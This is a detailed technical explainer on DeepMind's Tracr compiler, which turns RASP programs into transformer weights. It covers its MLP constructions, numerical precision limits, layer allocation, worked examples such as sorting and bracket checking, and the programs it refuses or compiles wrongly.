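Lindner and colleagues describe these MLPs as piecewise linear approximations. The approximation is flat almost everywhere and changes only on the short ramps, rather than interpolating smoothly between the known values. This suits a RASP program, which may apply discontinuous functions, such as a test of whether a number exceeds 1/2.

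The same steps can produce a categorical output. Each step then moves the 1 from the old value's dimension to the new value's, instead of adding the difference between two numbers. Selector width uses such an MLP to turn an attention head's average into a count.

A numerical MLP also writes f(0) at the BOS position. It reads only its input and the dimension `one`, which contain 0 and 1 there, just as they do at an ordinary position where the value is 0. If a Map marks the positions where `frac_prevs` is below 1/2, for example, it marks the BOS position too. A later attention head that falls back on the BOS token because its selector picks nothing would then read 1 instead of the default, 0. This again follows from the formulas and not from a run. In the component for selector width, the developers added a hidden unit that clears what the component leaves at the BOS position, but a numerical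 MLP has no input that distinguishes this position from an ordinary one with value 0.

### The setting mlp_exactness

Users can set the steepness E with the compiler setting `mlp_exactness`, which is 100 by default. According to DeepMind's documentation, larger values give a better approximation in theory, but very large ones can cause numerical problems. DeepMind recommends values between 1 and 100.

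If E is too low, the ramps are so wide that they reach the neighbouring input values. With the step formula above and thresholds halfway between neighbours, input values must be at least 2/E apart. Whole numbers are 1 apart, so E must be at least 2 for them, and the lower end of the recommended range would be too low. At the default E of 100, input values must be at least 0.02 apart.

Fractions can be closer together than that. The inferred set for `frac_prevs` contains 1/n for every n up to the maximum length. At a maximum length of 7, the closest values are 1/7 and 1/6, about 0.024 apart, which leaves enough room for the ramp. At a maximum length of 8, they are 1/8 and 1/7, about 0.018 apart, and the ramp between them begins just below 1/8. The step is then about 0.11 at 1/8 when it should be 0. If the function should return 0 at 1/8 and 1 at 1/7, the MLP returns about 0.11 at 1/8. The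 error is small for a smooth function, because its outputs at 1/8 and 1/7 are similar.

This construction requires E to be at least 2n(n − 1) for a maximum length of n, or 112 for 8 positions and 4,900 for 50. DeepMind's tests would not detect the problem because they give the numerical MLP only whole numbers and run selector width, which also works with fractions, on at most five tokens. For 20 and 50 tokens, they build the selector-width component but don't run it.

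The opposite risk is rounding error. Each step is the difference between two hidden units, which may both be very large but differ by only 1. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits. If E is 100 million and x is 1 above the threshold, the two units should be 100,000,001 and 100,000,000, but the computer stores both as 100,000,000, so their difference is 0 and the step disappears.

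With 32-bit numbers, an E of a few thousand is still safe for inputs between 0 and 1. With 16-bit numbers, even the default E of 100 can fail. The usual 16-bit format cannot represent every whole number above 2,048, so the extra 1 may get lost once x is more than about 20 above the threshold. DeepMind's integration tests, which check whole compiled programs, force 32-bit precision on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. According to a comment in the test code, TPUs otherwise use 16 bits.

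### What happens at a value the compiler missed

The steps also determine the MLP's output for an input missing from the value set. For example, at a maximum length of 3, the inferred set for `frac_prevs` lacks 2/3, so a later MLP that reads `frac_prevs` has only one step between 1/2 and 1.

With the threshold at the midpoint, 3/4, the input 2/3 falls below the ramp, so the MLP returns f(1/2). If f is the square, the output is 1/4 instead of 4/9. If f tests whether more than 60% of the tokens so far are "x", the output is 0 instead of 1. Tracr compiles the program without a warning, and the wrong output looks like any other.

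The same calculation for a maximum length of 5 shows how the five missing values behave:

| Actual value | Value whose output the MLP returns |
|---|---|
| 2/5 | 1/3 |
| 3/5 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 1 |

These results come from the construction, not from a run of Tracr. Moving the threshold between 1/2 and 1 could change the output at 2/3 from f(1/2) to f(1), but it could not in general produce f(2/3), because the compiler never evaluates the function at 2/3. Raising `mlp_exactness` doesn't help either, since it sharpens the existing steps without adding one for 2/3.

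Whether the error matters depends on the function. A test of whether at least half of the tokens are "x" still gives the right answer at 2/3, because f(1/2) and f(2/3) are both 1. Functions that distinguish between a missing value and the neighbour that replaces it give wrong answers. Conversion to a categorical s-op always has this problem. It stores 2/3 as 1/2, and a later `select` then treats the two as equal.

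### Linear combinations of two numerical inputs

For a weighted sum ax + by of two numerical s-ops, Tracr has an MLP that needs neither steps nor a value set. The only obstacle is the ReLU, which would erase negative numbers. Two hidden units get round it, because any number x satisfies:

```
x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
```

If x is 3, the right-hand side is 3 − 0, and if x is −3, it is 0 − 3. With two units for each input, the MLP needs four hidden units:

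```
ax + by = a(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) + b(ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y))
```

One of DeepMind's tests uses weights −2 and −1/2 with inputs 4 and 1, so the expected result is −8 − 1/2 = −8.5. Another test uses the same s-op for both inputs, with weights 1 and 2, so the expected result is three times the s-op's value. The categorical version would reject a program that uses the same s-op for both inputs.

Apart from rounding, this MLP gives the correct result for every number, including those the compiler did not infer. If a program subtracts the fraction of closing parentheses from the fraction of opening ones, the difference is correct even when one of the fractions is 2/3. An error can enter only later, when a numerical Map processes the difference using steps.

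The steps from the previous MLP would not extend easily to functions such as x × y. One set of steps can depend on x and another on y, but W₂ can only add their contributions. The result has the form g(x) + h(y), and a product cannot be written that way. The categorical version can compute such functions because it has a separate hidden unit for each pair of values.

### Why no gradient descent is needed

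Tracr has the function and a finite list of inputs, so it can evaluate the function at every input and write the results into the matrices. The remaining weights, such as the −1 in the logical "and" or the E in a step, are the same for every function. Tracr therefore doesn't need gradient descent, which researchers use to find weights when they have examples of what a network should do but don't know which weights would do it.

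DeepMind attributes the method to the theory of universal approximation, which shows that an MLP with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. One way to prove this is to approximate the function with many small steps, each built from hidden units. Tracr's numerical MLPs work the same way, but their task is easier because they only need to be right at the listed values.

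Huybrechs also writes the weights of ReLU networks directly, treating a network as a program, and constructs one that sorts its inputs exactly. This is possible because sorting is continuous, meaning that a small change in the inputs causes only a small change in the output. Many RASP functions have jumps, so Tracr needs steep ramps and a setting for their steepness.

### More than two inputs, and merged operations

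A Map takes one input and a SequenceMap takes two, so a function of three inputs needs nested operations. For x + y + z, one SequenceMap adds x and y, and another adds z to the result. If each input can be any whole number from 0 to 9 and every s-op is categorical, the first MLP has 10 × 10 = 100 hidden units. The intermediate sum has 19 possible values, so the second MLP has 19 × 10 = 190 hidden units.

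Nesting works for any function of three categorical inputs, but it can take more space. If the function doesn't split into simpler parts, the first operation has to preserve both inputs, for instance by computing 10x + y, which is different for each of the 100 pairs. The second MLP then combines these 100 values with the 10 values of z, which takes 1,000 hidden units. The intermediate s-op occupies 100 dimensions of the residual stream. Each further input with 10 values multiplies the size of the largest MLP by 10. The second MLP has to be in a later layer than the first because it uses the first one's output.

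Lindner and colleagues say that Tracr combines consecutive elementwise operations into a single s-op. For example, if a program adds 1 to each token and then doubles the result, a single Map can compute 2(x + 1). For the tokens 0, 1 and 2, its table gives 2, 4 and 6. The merged version needs one MLP instead of two and no dimensions for the intermediate result. But the residual stream then never contains x + 1, so a researcher who looks for that step in the compiled model will not find it.

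Tracr does not merge every chain of operations. In one of DeepMind's tests, a program adds two s-ops and then adds `indices` to the sum, and the test checks that the inner sum remains a separate node with its own value set. Merging two nested SequenceMaps would in general require an operation with three inputs, which Tracr's version of RASP does not have.

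## How the parts are placed in layers and assembled into a model

Tracr turns each `aggregate` into an attention head, whose QK matrix encodes the selector's predicate and whose OV matrix copies the selected values into the output's dimensions. Together with the MLPs, these heads cover every operation in the program, but Tracr has not yet ordered them. A transformer alternates attention and MLP layers in a fixed sequence, so the compiler must put each component in a later layer than any component whose output it reads. It then combines the components of each layer into one set of weights. Lindner and colleagues number the layers in pairs: Attn 1, MLP 1, Attn 2, MLP 2 and so on.

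### Depth decides the layer

Tracr first computes each node's depth, the length of the longest path from the inputs to that node. `tokens` and `indices` have depth 0, and every other s-op is one deeper than its deepest operand. Selectors add no depth, because each becomes part of the head that uses it. Components at depth 1 go into the first pair of layers, those at depth 2 into the second pair, and so on.

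In `frac_prevs`, the s-op `is_x` reads only `tokens` and has depth 1. `frac_prevs` itself reads `is_x` and has depth 2. This gives four layers, two of which do nothing:

| Layer | Component | Effect on the input x a c x |
|---|---|---|
| Attn 1 | none | none |
| MLP 1 | `is_x` | writes a 1 at both x tokens |
| Attn 2 | `frac_prevs` | writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | none | none |

Attn 1 is empty because the architecture always starts with an attention layer, and the program's only head can't run until the marks exist. MLP 2 is empty because every attention layer is paired with an MLP, and the program has finished by then. A layer whose weights are all zero adds nothing to the residual stream. A head with zero weights still attends to every position equally, but its OV matrix copies nothing.

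Two consecutive depths can share a pair if the shallower one contains only heads and the deeper one only MLPs. Attention runs before the MLP within a pair, so the MLPs can use the heads' results immediately. The program `pair_balance`, which subtracts the running fraction of closing parentheses from that of opening ones, benefits from this rule:

| Operation | Component | Depth | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
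| mark "(" and mark ")" | two MLPs | 1 | MLP 1 |
| fraction of each so far | two heads | 2 | Attn 2 |
| subtraction | one MLP | 3 | MLP 2 |

With the rule, `pair_balance` needs the same four layers as `frac_prevs`, and the subtraction fills the MLP that was empty in `frac_prevs`. The subtraction would otherwise end up in MLP 3, and the model would have six layers.

### Correct but sometimes too deep

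With this layout, the model always computes an operand before running the operation that reads it. The operand has a smaller depth, so it normally sits in an earlier pair. The only exception is a head that shares a pair with the MLP that reads its output, and in that case the head runs first.

Some empty layers are unavoidable. In DeepMind's test of layer allocation, the longest chain of dependent components is MLP, MLP, head, head, MLP. Consecutive MLPs need an attention layer between them and consecutive heads need an MLP layer, so the chain runs through MLP 1, MLP 2, Attn 3, Attn 4 and MLP 4. Tracr finds this layout, which is the shortest possible.

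In other graphs Tracr uses more layers than necessary. Here is a small one:

```
tokens --> head --> MLP A --+
                            +--> MLP C
tokens --> MLP B -----------+
```

| Component | Depth | Layer Tracr chooses | Earliest possible layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| head | 1 | Attn 1 | Attn 1 |
| MLP B | 1 | MLP 1 | MLP 1 |
| MLP A | 2 | MLP 2 | MLP 1 |
| MLP C | 3 | MLP 3 | MLP 2 |

MLP A depends only on the head's result, so it could run in MLP 1 alongside MLP B. But MLP B has the same depth as the head, so that depth does not contain only heads. The merging rule therefore does not apply, and Tracr builds six layers when four would be enough.

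According to a comment in the code, it is easy to find cases where the heuristic uses more layers than necessary. Lindner and colleagues describe finding the smallest model as a combinatorial optimization problem, which they left out of scope, and suggest that a constraint solver could replace the heuristic. The extra layers do not change the output, but they mean that the depth of a compiled model is only an upper limit on the number of layers its algorithm needs.

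### From components to weight matrices

Tracr first builds the whole model in Craft, where it already works as a transformer with named dimensions. Components in the same layer have to become one layer. For MLPs, Tracr places the first matrices side by side and stacks the second ones on top of each other. With A₁ and A₂ as the matrices of one MLP and B₁ and B₂ as those of another:

```
W₁ = [A₁  B₁]        W₂ = [A₂]
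                          [B₂]

ReLU(x W₁) W₂ = ReLU(x A₁) A₂ + ReLU(x B₁) B₂
```

The combined layer computes exactly the sum of the two MLPs. In `pair_balance`, the MLPs that mark the two kinds of parenthesis have one hidden unit each, so MLP 1 has two. Attention heads are simpler to combine because a multi-head attention layer already adds the outputs of its heads.

Stacking requires the hidden units of different MLPs to have different names, since Craft merges dimensions with the same name. The published code violates this in one place. Every selector-width component has a hidden unit that clears the BOS position, and these units all have the same name. If two selector widths share a layer, the merged unit has the value 2 at the BOS token instead of 1. The layer then subtracts each leftover value twice, which leaves −1 instead of 0. This could cause errors in a later head that uses one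 of the widths as a key. This conclusion comes from reading the code without running it.

A standard attention layer stores four matrices per head, so Tracr has to split W_QK into a query and a key matrix, and W_OV into a value and an output matrix. For example, in the small head built by hand at the start, which averaged 10 and 20, W_QK has a single entry, 100, in the row for "constant" and the column for "mark". The query matrix can read "constant" with a weight of 100 and the key matrix can read "mark" with a weight of 1, so their product is still 100 times the mark. The value matrix reads "number" and the output matrix writes to "result", both with a weight of 1.

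Every layer must also have the same number of heads, the same query and key length, and the same number of MLP hidden units. Tracr sets each size to the largest that any component needs and fills the unused space in the others with zeros. In `pair_balance`, Attn 1 therefore has two heads, like Attn 2, even though Attn 1 does nothing.

Padding affects the scores too, because a standard attention layer divides them by the square root of the query length. If another head needs queries of length 4, the hand-built head gets three extra columns of zeros and the layer divides its scores by 2. Its query weight must then be 200 to keep the scores at 100. Lindner and colleagues split the matrices by hand and note that a matrix factorization could give more efficient results.

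The embeddings and the unembedding complete the model. If the output is categorical, the unembedding returns the value whose dimension has the largest entry, so small errors from the softmax don't change the output. If the output is numerical, it returns the number unchanged.

### Why there is no layer normalization

GPT models apply layer normalization before every layer. It subtracts the mean of the entries at each position, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each dimension. Lindner and colleagues remove it without giving a reason, but it would corrupt Tracr's encodings.

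In `frac_prevs`, after MLP 1 has run, the position of an "x" contains four ones and ten zeros. The position of the "a" contains three ones and eleven zeros. Leaving aside the learned scale and offset, normalization would change them as follows:

| Position | Each 1 becomes | Each 0 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.58 | −0.63 |
| a | 1.91 | −0.52 |

With layer normalization, the dimension `one` would no longer be constant. A learned scale and offset could not fix this, because they are the same at every position while the distortion varies. The effect on attention scores would be even worse. With one-hot vectors, each score is a single entry of the QK matrix. If the zeros became negative, each score would mix many entries, and the selected positions would no longer have equal scores. Because Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 before the softmax, even a modest difference would put nearly all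 the attention on one position, and the head could no longer compute an average.

### The reference model and conversions

Tracr builds the finished model in Haiku, DeepMind's library for writing neural networks in JAX (Google's system for numerical computing). Besides its output, the model returns the residual stream after each layer, each layer's contribution to that stream, and the attention scores before the softmax, so a researcher can follow the program step by step.

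DeepMind's documentation describes this model as a kind of documentation in code that defines what each parameter means. DeepMind expects users to write adapters that copy the parameters into other transformer implementations. Lindner and colleagues say that supporting another implementation requires changing only the last compilation step, because the Craft model does not depend on any particular implementation.

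Soon after Tracr's release, the developer of TransformerLens, a PyTorch library for mechanistic interpretability, published a rough demonstration of converting compiled models to PyTorch, which lets researchers use their existing PyTorch tools on them. The conversion has to reproduce the model's settings as well as its weights. The MLPs use ReLU, there is no layer normalization, and attention runs in both directions unless the user chose a causal model.

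### Sorting three numbers, layer by layer

Sorting uses both kinds of layer and moves tokens between positions. This program sorts a sequence of distinct numbers:

```
target_pos = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
sort       = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
```

For each token, the program counts how many tokens are smaller. That count is the token's position in the sorted sequence, since positions start at 0. A second selector then matches each position with the token that belongs there.

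The first line of the listing that Lindner and colleagues print has `<=` where it should have `<`. Their text describes counting smaller elements, and DeepMind's program library also uses `<`. With `<=`, every token would count itself as well, so the counts for [3, 1, 2] would be 3, 1 and 2. No token would be assigned to position 0, the 1 and the 2 would each end up one position too far to the right, and the 3 would be assigned to position 3, which doesn't exist.

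`target_pos` has depth 1. As a selector width it needs both a head and an MLP, so it fills Attn 1 and MLP 1. `sort` has depth 2 and goes into Attn 2. MLP 2 is empty. With the vocabulary {1, 2, 3} and a maximum length of 3, the rules for value sets give the model 17 dimensions:

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| tokens, including BOS and padding | 5 |
| positions | 3 |
| constant | 1 |
| output of the counting head | 1 |
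| `target_pos`, with the values 0 to 3 | 4 |
| `sort`, with the values 1 to 3 | 3 |

On the input [3, 1, 2], the layers write the following values:

| Position | Token | Smaller tokens | Attn 1 | MLP 1: `target_pos` | Attn 2: `sort` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |

1. The head in Attn 1 attends to the smaller tokens and always to the BOS token as well, and it averages the dimension `tokens:bos`. That dimension is 1 at the BOS token and 0 elsewhere, so the result is 1/(1 + w) for w smaller tokens. At the position of the 3, the head spreads its attention over the BOS token, the 1 and the 2, which gives 1/3.
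2. MLP 1 turns the fractions 1/3, 1 and 1/2 back into the counts 2, 0 and 1 and stores them as one-hot vectors. It also clears what the head and the MLP wrote at the BOS position.
3. Attn 2 compares each position's index with the counts. Position 0 looks for the count 0 and finds it at position 1, so it copies the token 1 from there. Position 1 finds the count 1 at position 2 and copies the 2. Position 2 finds the count 2 at position 0 and copies the 3.

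The output is [1, 2, 3]. The sorting model is one of the two that Lindner and colleagues later compress.

### Sorting with duplicates

The program fails if a number occurs twice. On [2, 1, 2], the counts are 1, 0 and 1, so both 2s go to position 1 and no token goes to position 2. Weiss and colleagues break such ties with a combined selector. Tracr does not support combined selectors, so Lindner and colleagues make the numbers distinct before sorting by adding a small multiple of the index to each key, the number that determines a token's place in the order.

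The multiple must be small enough never to change the order of two different keys. For whole numbers, the index divided by the maximum length works, since it is always below 1. With a maximum length of 3:

| Token | Index | Key | Smaller keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 2/3 | 2 |

The tokens now have three different target positions, and the result is [1, 2, 2]. Equal tokens also keep their original order. This matters if the program sorts other values by these keys, as the version by Lindner and colleagues can.

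The formula printed in the paper does not match this description. It adds the index and a constant to the key, then divides the whole sum by the maximum length. For the input [2, 1], this gives both tokens the same key, because 2 + 0 equals 1 + 1. Dividing only the index fixes this.

The compiled model has one more pair of layers than the simple sort. Attn 1 is empty and MLP 1 computes the new keys. Attn 2 and MLP 2 then count the smaller keys, Attn 3 moves the tokens, and MLP 3 is empty. The new keys also make the model wider, since every combination of number and index has its own key. Ten numbers and a maximum length of 10 give 100 possible keys, which take 100 dimensions of the residual stream and 100 hidden units in MLP 1.

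### Checking brackets

The largest program that Lindner and colleagues present, `dyck-n`, is meant to check whether a sequence with n types of bracket is balanced. They compile it for the two types and {}. It uses `pair_balance` for each type and tests two conditions: no balance may be negative anywhere, and every balance must be 0 at the last position. Apart from conversions between encodings, the computation runs through these stages:

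| Stage | Layer type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | attention and MLP | length of the input |
| 1 | MLP | a mark for each of the four bracket symbols |
| 2 | attention | the running fraction of each symbol, in four heads |
| 3 | MLP | the balance of and the balance of {} |
| 4 | MLP | whether each balance is negative and whether it is 0 |
| 5 | MLP | whether any balance is negative and whether all are 0 |
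| 6 | attention | both answers, made available at every position |
| 7 | MLP | 1 if the sequence passes both tests, otherwise 0 |

The two answers in stage 6 need different heads. One head averages the "any negative" marks over the whole input, and an average above 0 means at least one position had a negative balance. The other head copies the "all 0" answer from the last position to all the others. It needs the length of the input to find the last position.

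The length calculation also makes the model deeper than necessary. The program subtracts 1 from the length to get the index of the last position, and this subtraction is an MLP at the same depth as the four heads in stage 2. As in the small graph above, a single MLP among the heads prevents the merge. Tracr's rules then put the balances in MLP 3, although they could go into MLP 2, and this pushes every later stage deeper too.

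The program also accepts some sequences that it should reject, because it checks each type of bracket separately. In "({)}", the brackets cross, but both balances pass:

| | ( | { | ) | } |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balance of | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| balance of {} | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

Neither balance is ever negative, and both end at 0. The set of sequences that pass this weaker test is called Shuffle-Dyck. The weaker test is equivalent to the full one only when there is one type of bracket. With more types, a researcher who assumes that the compiled model checks proper nesting would be testing interpretability tools against the wrong algorithm.

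## Which programs Tracr refuses and which it compiles wrongly

Tracr refuses some programs before it builds anything and others while it infers their values. It also compiles some programs into models that give wrong answers, without a warning. A program that averages the input tokens can end in any of these ways, depending on how the programmer writes it:

```
everywhere = select(tokens, tokens, true)
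mean       = aggregate(everywhere, tokens)
```

With the vocabulary {1, 2, 3}, the rules in Tracr's code give these outcomes:

| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `tokens` marked as numerical | refused before compilation |
| `tokens` categorical, `mean` numerical | refused before compilation |
| a Map turns the tokens into numbers, then `aggregate` averages them | refused during value inference |
| everything categorical, which is the default | compiles, but the model is wrong |

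### Refused before compilation

Before it traces the graph, Tracr checks the encodings and default values of the program's expressions against a list of rules. This static check needs no input sequence. If an expression breaks a rule, Tracr stops with an error that names the expression and gives the reason. Programmers can also run the check by itself.

| Refused | Reason in the weights | Rewrite |
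|---|---|---|
| numerical `tokens` or `indices` | the embeddings write one-hot vectors | convert with a Map |
| numerical keys or queries | a weight between two numbers can only multiply them | convert to categorical with a Map |
| `aggregate` with different input and output encodings | the OV matrix pairs each input dimension with one output dimension | put a Map before or after it |
| a default other than None (categorical) or 0 (numerical) | a head that falls back on the BOS token copies zeros | add the default afterwards |
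| non-linear function of two s-ops, if any input or the output is numerical | the MLP needs a hidden unit for each pair of one-hot values | convert, or split into sums and one-input functions |
| linear combination with a categorical input or output | the weights scale a number, and a one-hot vector is not one | convert with a Map |

Some of these rules come from Tracr's design, not from limits of transformers. An attention head could average the categorical tokens 1, 2 and 3 into a numerical output if its OV matrix had the entries 1, 2 and 3 in the rows for those tokens. On the input 1, 2, 3, the head would give each token a weight of 1/3 and write (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. Tracr's function for building heads cannot produce this matrix because it requires as many output dimensions as input dimensions. No OV matrix can convert a number into a one-hot vector, because the matrix is linear. Doubling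 the number would double the whole output vector instead of moving the 1 to another dimension.

The rule about defaults is also stricter than the weights require. Tracr's attention component has a setting for other defaults, which it stores in the OV matrix's row for `tokens:bos`. DeepMind tests the component with defaults from −3 to 2, but the compiler accepts only 0 for numerical aggregates. A programmer who wants −1 for empty rows can compute the selector's width, use a Map to mark positions of width 0 with a 1, and subtract the result from the aggregate. This takes one extra head and three extra MLPs. A categorical aggregate needs a longer workaround, because a lookup table maps None to None. The programmer can number the values from 1 upwards, add the default's number where the row is empty, and convert the sum back.

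For non-linear functions of two numbers, the obvious rewrite is to convert both to categorical s-ops and use a lookup table. A product also has a cheaper form:

```
x × y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4
```

For 3 and 4, this gives (49 − 1)/4 = 12. Tracr accepts every step because the sum and the differences are linear combinations and each square is a Map with one input. If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 99, the sum and the difference x − y have 199 possible values each. By the counts for step-based MLPs, the two squares take 794 hidden units and the three linear combinations take 12. A lookup table for all pairs would take 10,000. But the smaller form needs three MLP layers in a row, and its squares depend on the inferred value sets being correct.

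Two of the error messages can mislead. The one for numerical `indices` reports a problem with tokens, and the one for mismatched encodings prints the output's encoding under "Input" and the input's under "Output". The check can also miss an error because it skips an operand if it has already visited an expression with the same name.

### Refused during value inference

The version of `mean` that first turns the tokens into numbers passes the static check because all its encodings match. Tracr refuses it in the next step, while computing which averages can occur, because the rule for numerical aggregates assumes values of 0 or 1, and the tokens 2 and 3 are neither.

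The attention head itself could compute the mean. In DeepMind's tests, the attention component averages the numbers from 1 to 5, with an expected result of 3, and averages −1, 0 and 1 to get 0. Tracr lacks only the list of possible results, which a later MLP might need. It refuses to compile the program even when `mean` is the final output and no later step uses it.

Because the check drops fractions, every number strictly between −1 and 2 passes:

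| Inferred values | After dropping fractions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/3, 1/2, 1 | 0, 1 | accepted |
| −0.5, 1.9 | 0, 1 | accepted |
| −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | refused |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | refused |

For the fractions Tracr accepts, the head still computes the right average, but a later Map can give wrong results because the set of values Tracr inferred is incomplete.

The check can also refuse a program because of values that never occur. Suppose a program marks "(" in one numerical s-op and ")" in another, adds the two marks and averages the sum. No token is both symbols, so the sum is always 0 or 1. Tracr pairs every value of one mark with every value of the other, infers that the sum can be 0, 1 or 2, and refuses the program. A single Map that tests for either symbol avoids this.

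To average other numbers, a programmer can split them into binary digits, average each digit and add up the results with the right weights. The tokens 1, 2 and 3 need two digits:

| Token | Ones digit | Twos digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| average | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The mean is 2/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 2. Tracr accepts this version because it averages only zeros and ones and combines the averages linearly. It needs one head per digit, so numbers up to 100 need seven heads.

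### Compiled without a warning

Tracr compiles `mean` even if the programmer leaves everything in it categorical. On the input 1, 2, 3, the head averages three one-hot vectors and writes 1/3 into each of the three output dimensions. The correct answer is 2, but the unembedding selects the largest entry and all three are equal, so the order of the dimensions or a rounding error determines which token the model returns.

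Lindner and colleagues state that categorical values work only if the head never attends to more than one token. This is slightly stricter than necessary. Several positions with the same value average to the same one-hot vector, so the result is wrong only if the selected values differ. Whether they differ depends on the input, so the compiler cannot determine this from the encodings.

Tracr therefore comes with a second check, the dynamic validator. It runs the RASP program, not the compiled model, on one input that the user supplies and inspects every aggregate:

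1. For a categorical aggregate, it tests whether each output is None or one of the values that the aggregate reads.
2. For a numerical aggregate, it tests whether the values are exactly 0 or 1. It does not drop fractions, so it catches those that slip past the compiler if they occur on the chosen input.

The compiler never runs this validator, so the user has to call it. Its test for categorical aggregates also has a gap, because an average can happen to equal one of the inputs. With the vocabulary {1, 2, 3, 4}, the code implies the following results for `mean`, although nobody has confirmed them here with a run:

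| Input | Correct mean | Validator | Model's entries for 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2 | passes | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | passes | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | reports an error | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

The model's output is correct for the first input and wrong for the second, but the validator passes both. DeepMind's test uses the third input, where 2.5 is not among the tokens.

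Trying more inputs helps with this program, because the input 1, 2 gives the illegal value 1.5. With a vocabulary of three tokens and a maximum length of 5, there are only 363 possible inputs, so a user can try them all. With ten tokens and a maximum length of 10, there are more than 11 billion.

Some programs pass on every input and are still wrong. Take this fragment of a larger program, where the predicate compares a key with a query:

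```
pick   = select(indices, indices, key == 0 or key == 2 * query)
middle = aggregate(pick, indices)
```

On an input of length 3, position 1 selects positions 0 and 2, whose average is 1. Positions 0 and 2 select only position 0. At any length, each position selects either position 0 alone or two positions whose average is its own index, so every output is a valid index and the validator never reports an error. But in the length-3 example, the compiled model writes 1/2 into the dimensions for 0 and 2 at position 1, and nothing into the dimension for the correct answer, 1. A better test would check whether all the values selected in each row are the same.

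The validator also can't find errors inside the MLPs, such as negative outputs that the ReLU clips, because it never runs the compiled model. A more direct check is to run the compiled model and compare its output with the RASP program's. DeepMind's integration tests compare compiled models' outputs with expected outputs and allow numerical results to differ by about 0.5%.

### Padding and causal attention

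Padding can cause another silent error. For example, a program might use `select(indices, indices, >=)` to compute, at each position, the fraction of tokens from there to the end that are "x". On the input x x a, the first position should get 2/3, but if the user appends two padding tokens to reach a length of 5, it gets 2/5.

Padding positions have ordinary position embeddings, so a selector that compares positions picks them like any others. A selector that compares tokens ignores them, because the QK matrix has no entries for the padding token. Judging from the code, Tracr does not mask the padding in any other way. DeepMind's tests with padding cover only reversing a sequence and computing its length, which both work because `length` compares tokens.

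Causal attention changes what some programs compute. Lindner and colleagues point out that `length` no longer gives the length of the input, because a position cannot see later tokens. In the reversing program that Lindner and colleagues published with the code, the effect on the input 1, 2, 3 is as follows:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `length` | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `opp_index` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
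| output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every position copies the first token. Tracr includes a separate evaluator that applies the causal mask to a RASP program, so a programmer can discover this before compiling. The dynamic validator does not apply the mask, so for a causal model it can report errors that won't occur and miss others that will.

### What lies outside the design

A compiled model rejects any input longer than the maximum length set at compilation. Removing the length check would not help, because later positions have no embeddings. The MLP that computes selector width also has no steps for counts above the maximum length, so it would return the maximum length for any larger count.

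Programs that never mention `tokens`, such as `3*indices`, fail only in the last stage of compilation, when the Craft model is already complete. The programmer can avoid this by using a function of `indices` and `tokens` that ignores the token. The program `tokens` by itself also fails, apparently because it has no MLPs or heads, so the code that assigns components to layers tries to take the minimum depth of an empty list.

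Other limits come from RASP itself. A selector either picks a position or leaves it out, so a compiled head gives equal weight to all the positions it picks, whereas a trained head can put 70% of its attention on one token and 30% on another. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this binary attention limits the algorithms RASP can implement.

Tracr lacks most boolean combinations of ordinary selectors. It also does not implement `select_best`, an operation that Weiss and colleagues sketched as an extension to RASP. `select_best` would keep only the highest-scoring position among those that a selector picks, which helps to match brackets. A closing bracket belongs to the last earlier opening bracket at the same depth, and `select_best` could find it by using the position as the score. Without `select_best`, the program first has to number the brackets at each depth. Their program for two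 types of bracket needs four layers with up to two heads each in plain RASP, and three layers with one head each with `select_best`.

Compiled models also differ from language models in their output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some of its components work by making certain tokens more or less likely. A RASP program returns only one value at each position, so it can use `frac_prevs` to output the frequency of one token but can't return a frequency for every token in the vocabulary. A researcher therefore can't use a compiled model to test whether a tool finds components that only shift probabilities. Lindner and colleagues think an extended RASP could support this.

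### Which of the original RASP programs compile

Lindner and colleagues report that they could compile programs for all the tasks in the RASP paper, after changing "a few programs" to use only supported features. They also say that programmers can rewrite any RASP program to fit Tracr's restrictions. These claims are about tasks. Of the programs that Weiss and colleagues wrote for the seven tasks in their experiments, most do not compile as they stand:

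| Task | Obstacle in the original program |
|---|---|
| reverse a sequence | none, once `length` uses selector width |
| count each token (histogram) | none |
| count the tokens that share a frequency (double histogram) | selectors joined by "and" |
| sort | selectors joined by "and" and "or" |
| list tokens by frequency | the same as for sorting |
| check every prefix for balance, one type of bracket | position multiplied by an average |
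| check every prefix for balance, two types of bracket | selectors joined by "and", and the same multiplication |

The program for one type of bracket is easy to rewrite. The original counts the brackets so far by multiplying the fraction of brackets by the number of positions, but Tracr refuses to multiply a numerical average by another s-op. The program only needs the sign of the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, and subtracting the two fractions gives the same sign.

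Handling two types of bracket is much harder. Lindner and colleagues print no program for this task, and their `dyck-n` accepts "({)}", which a correct solution must reject. They therefore provide no working program to support their claim.

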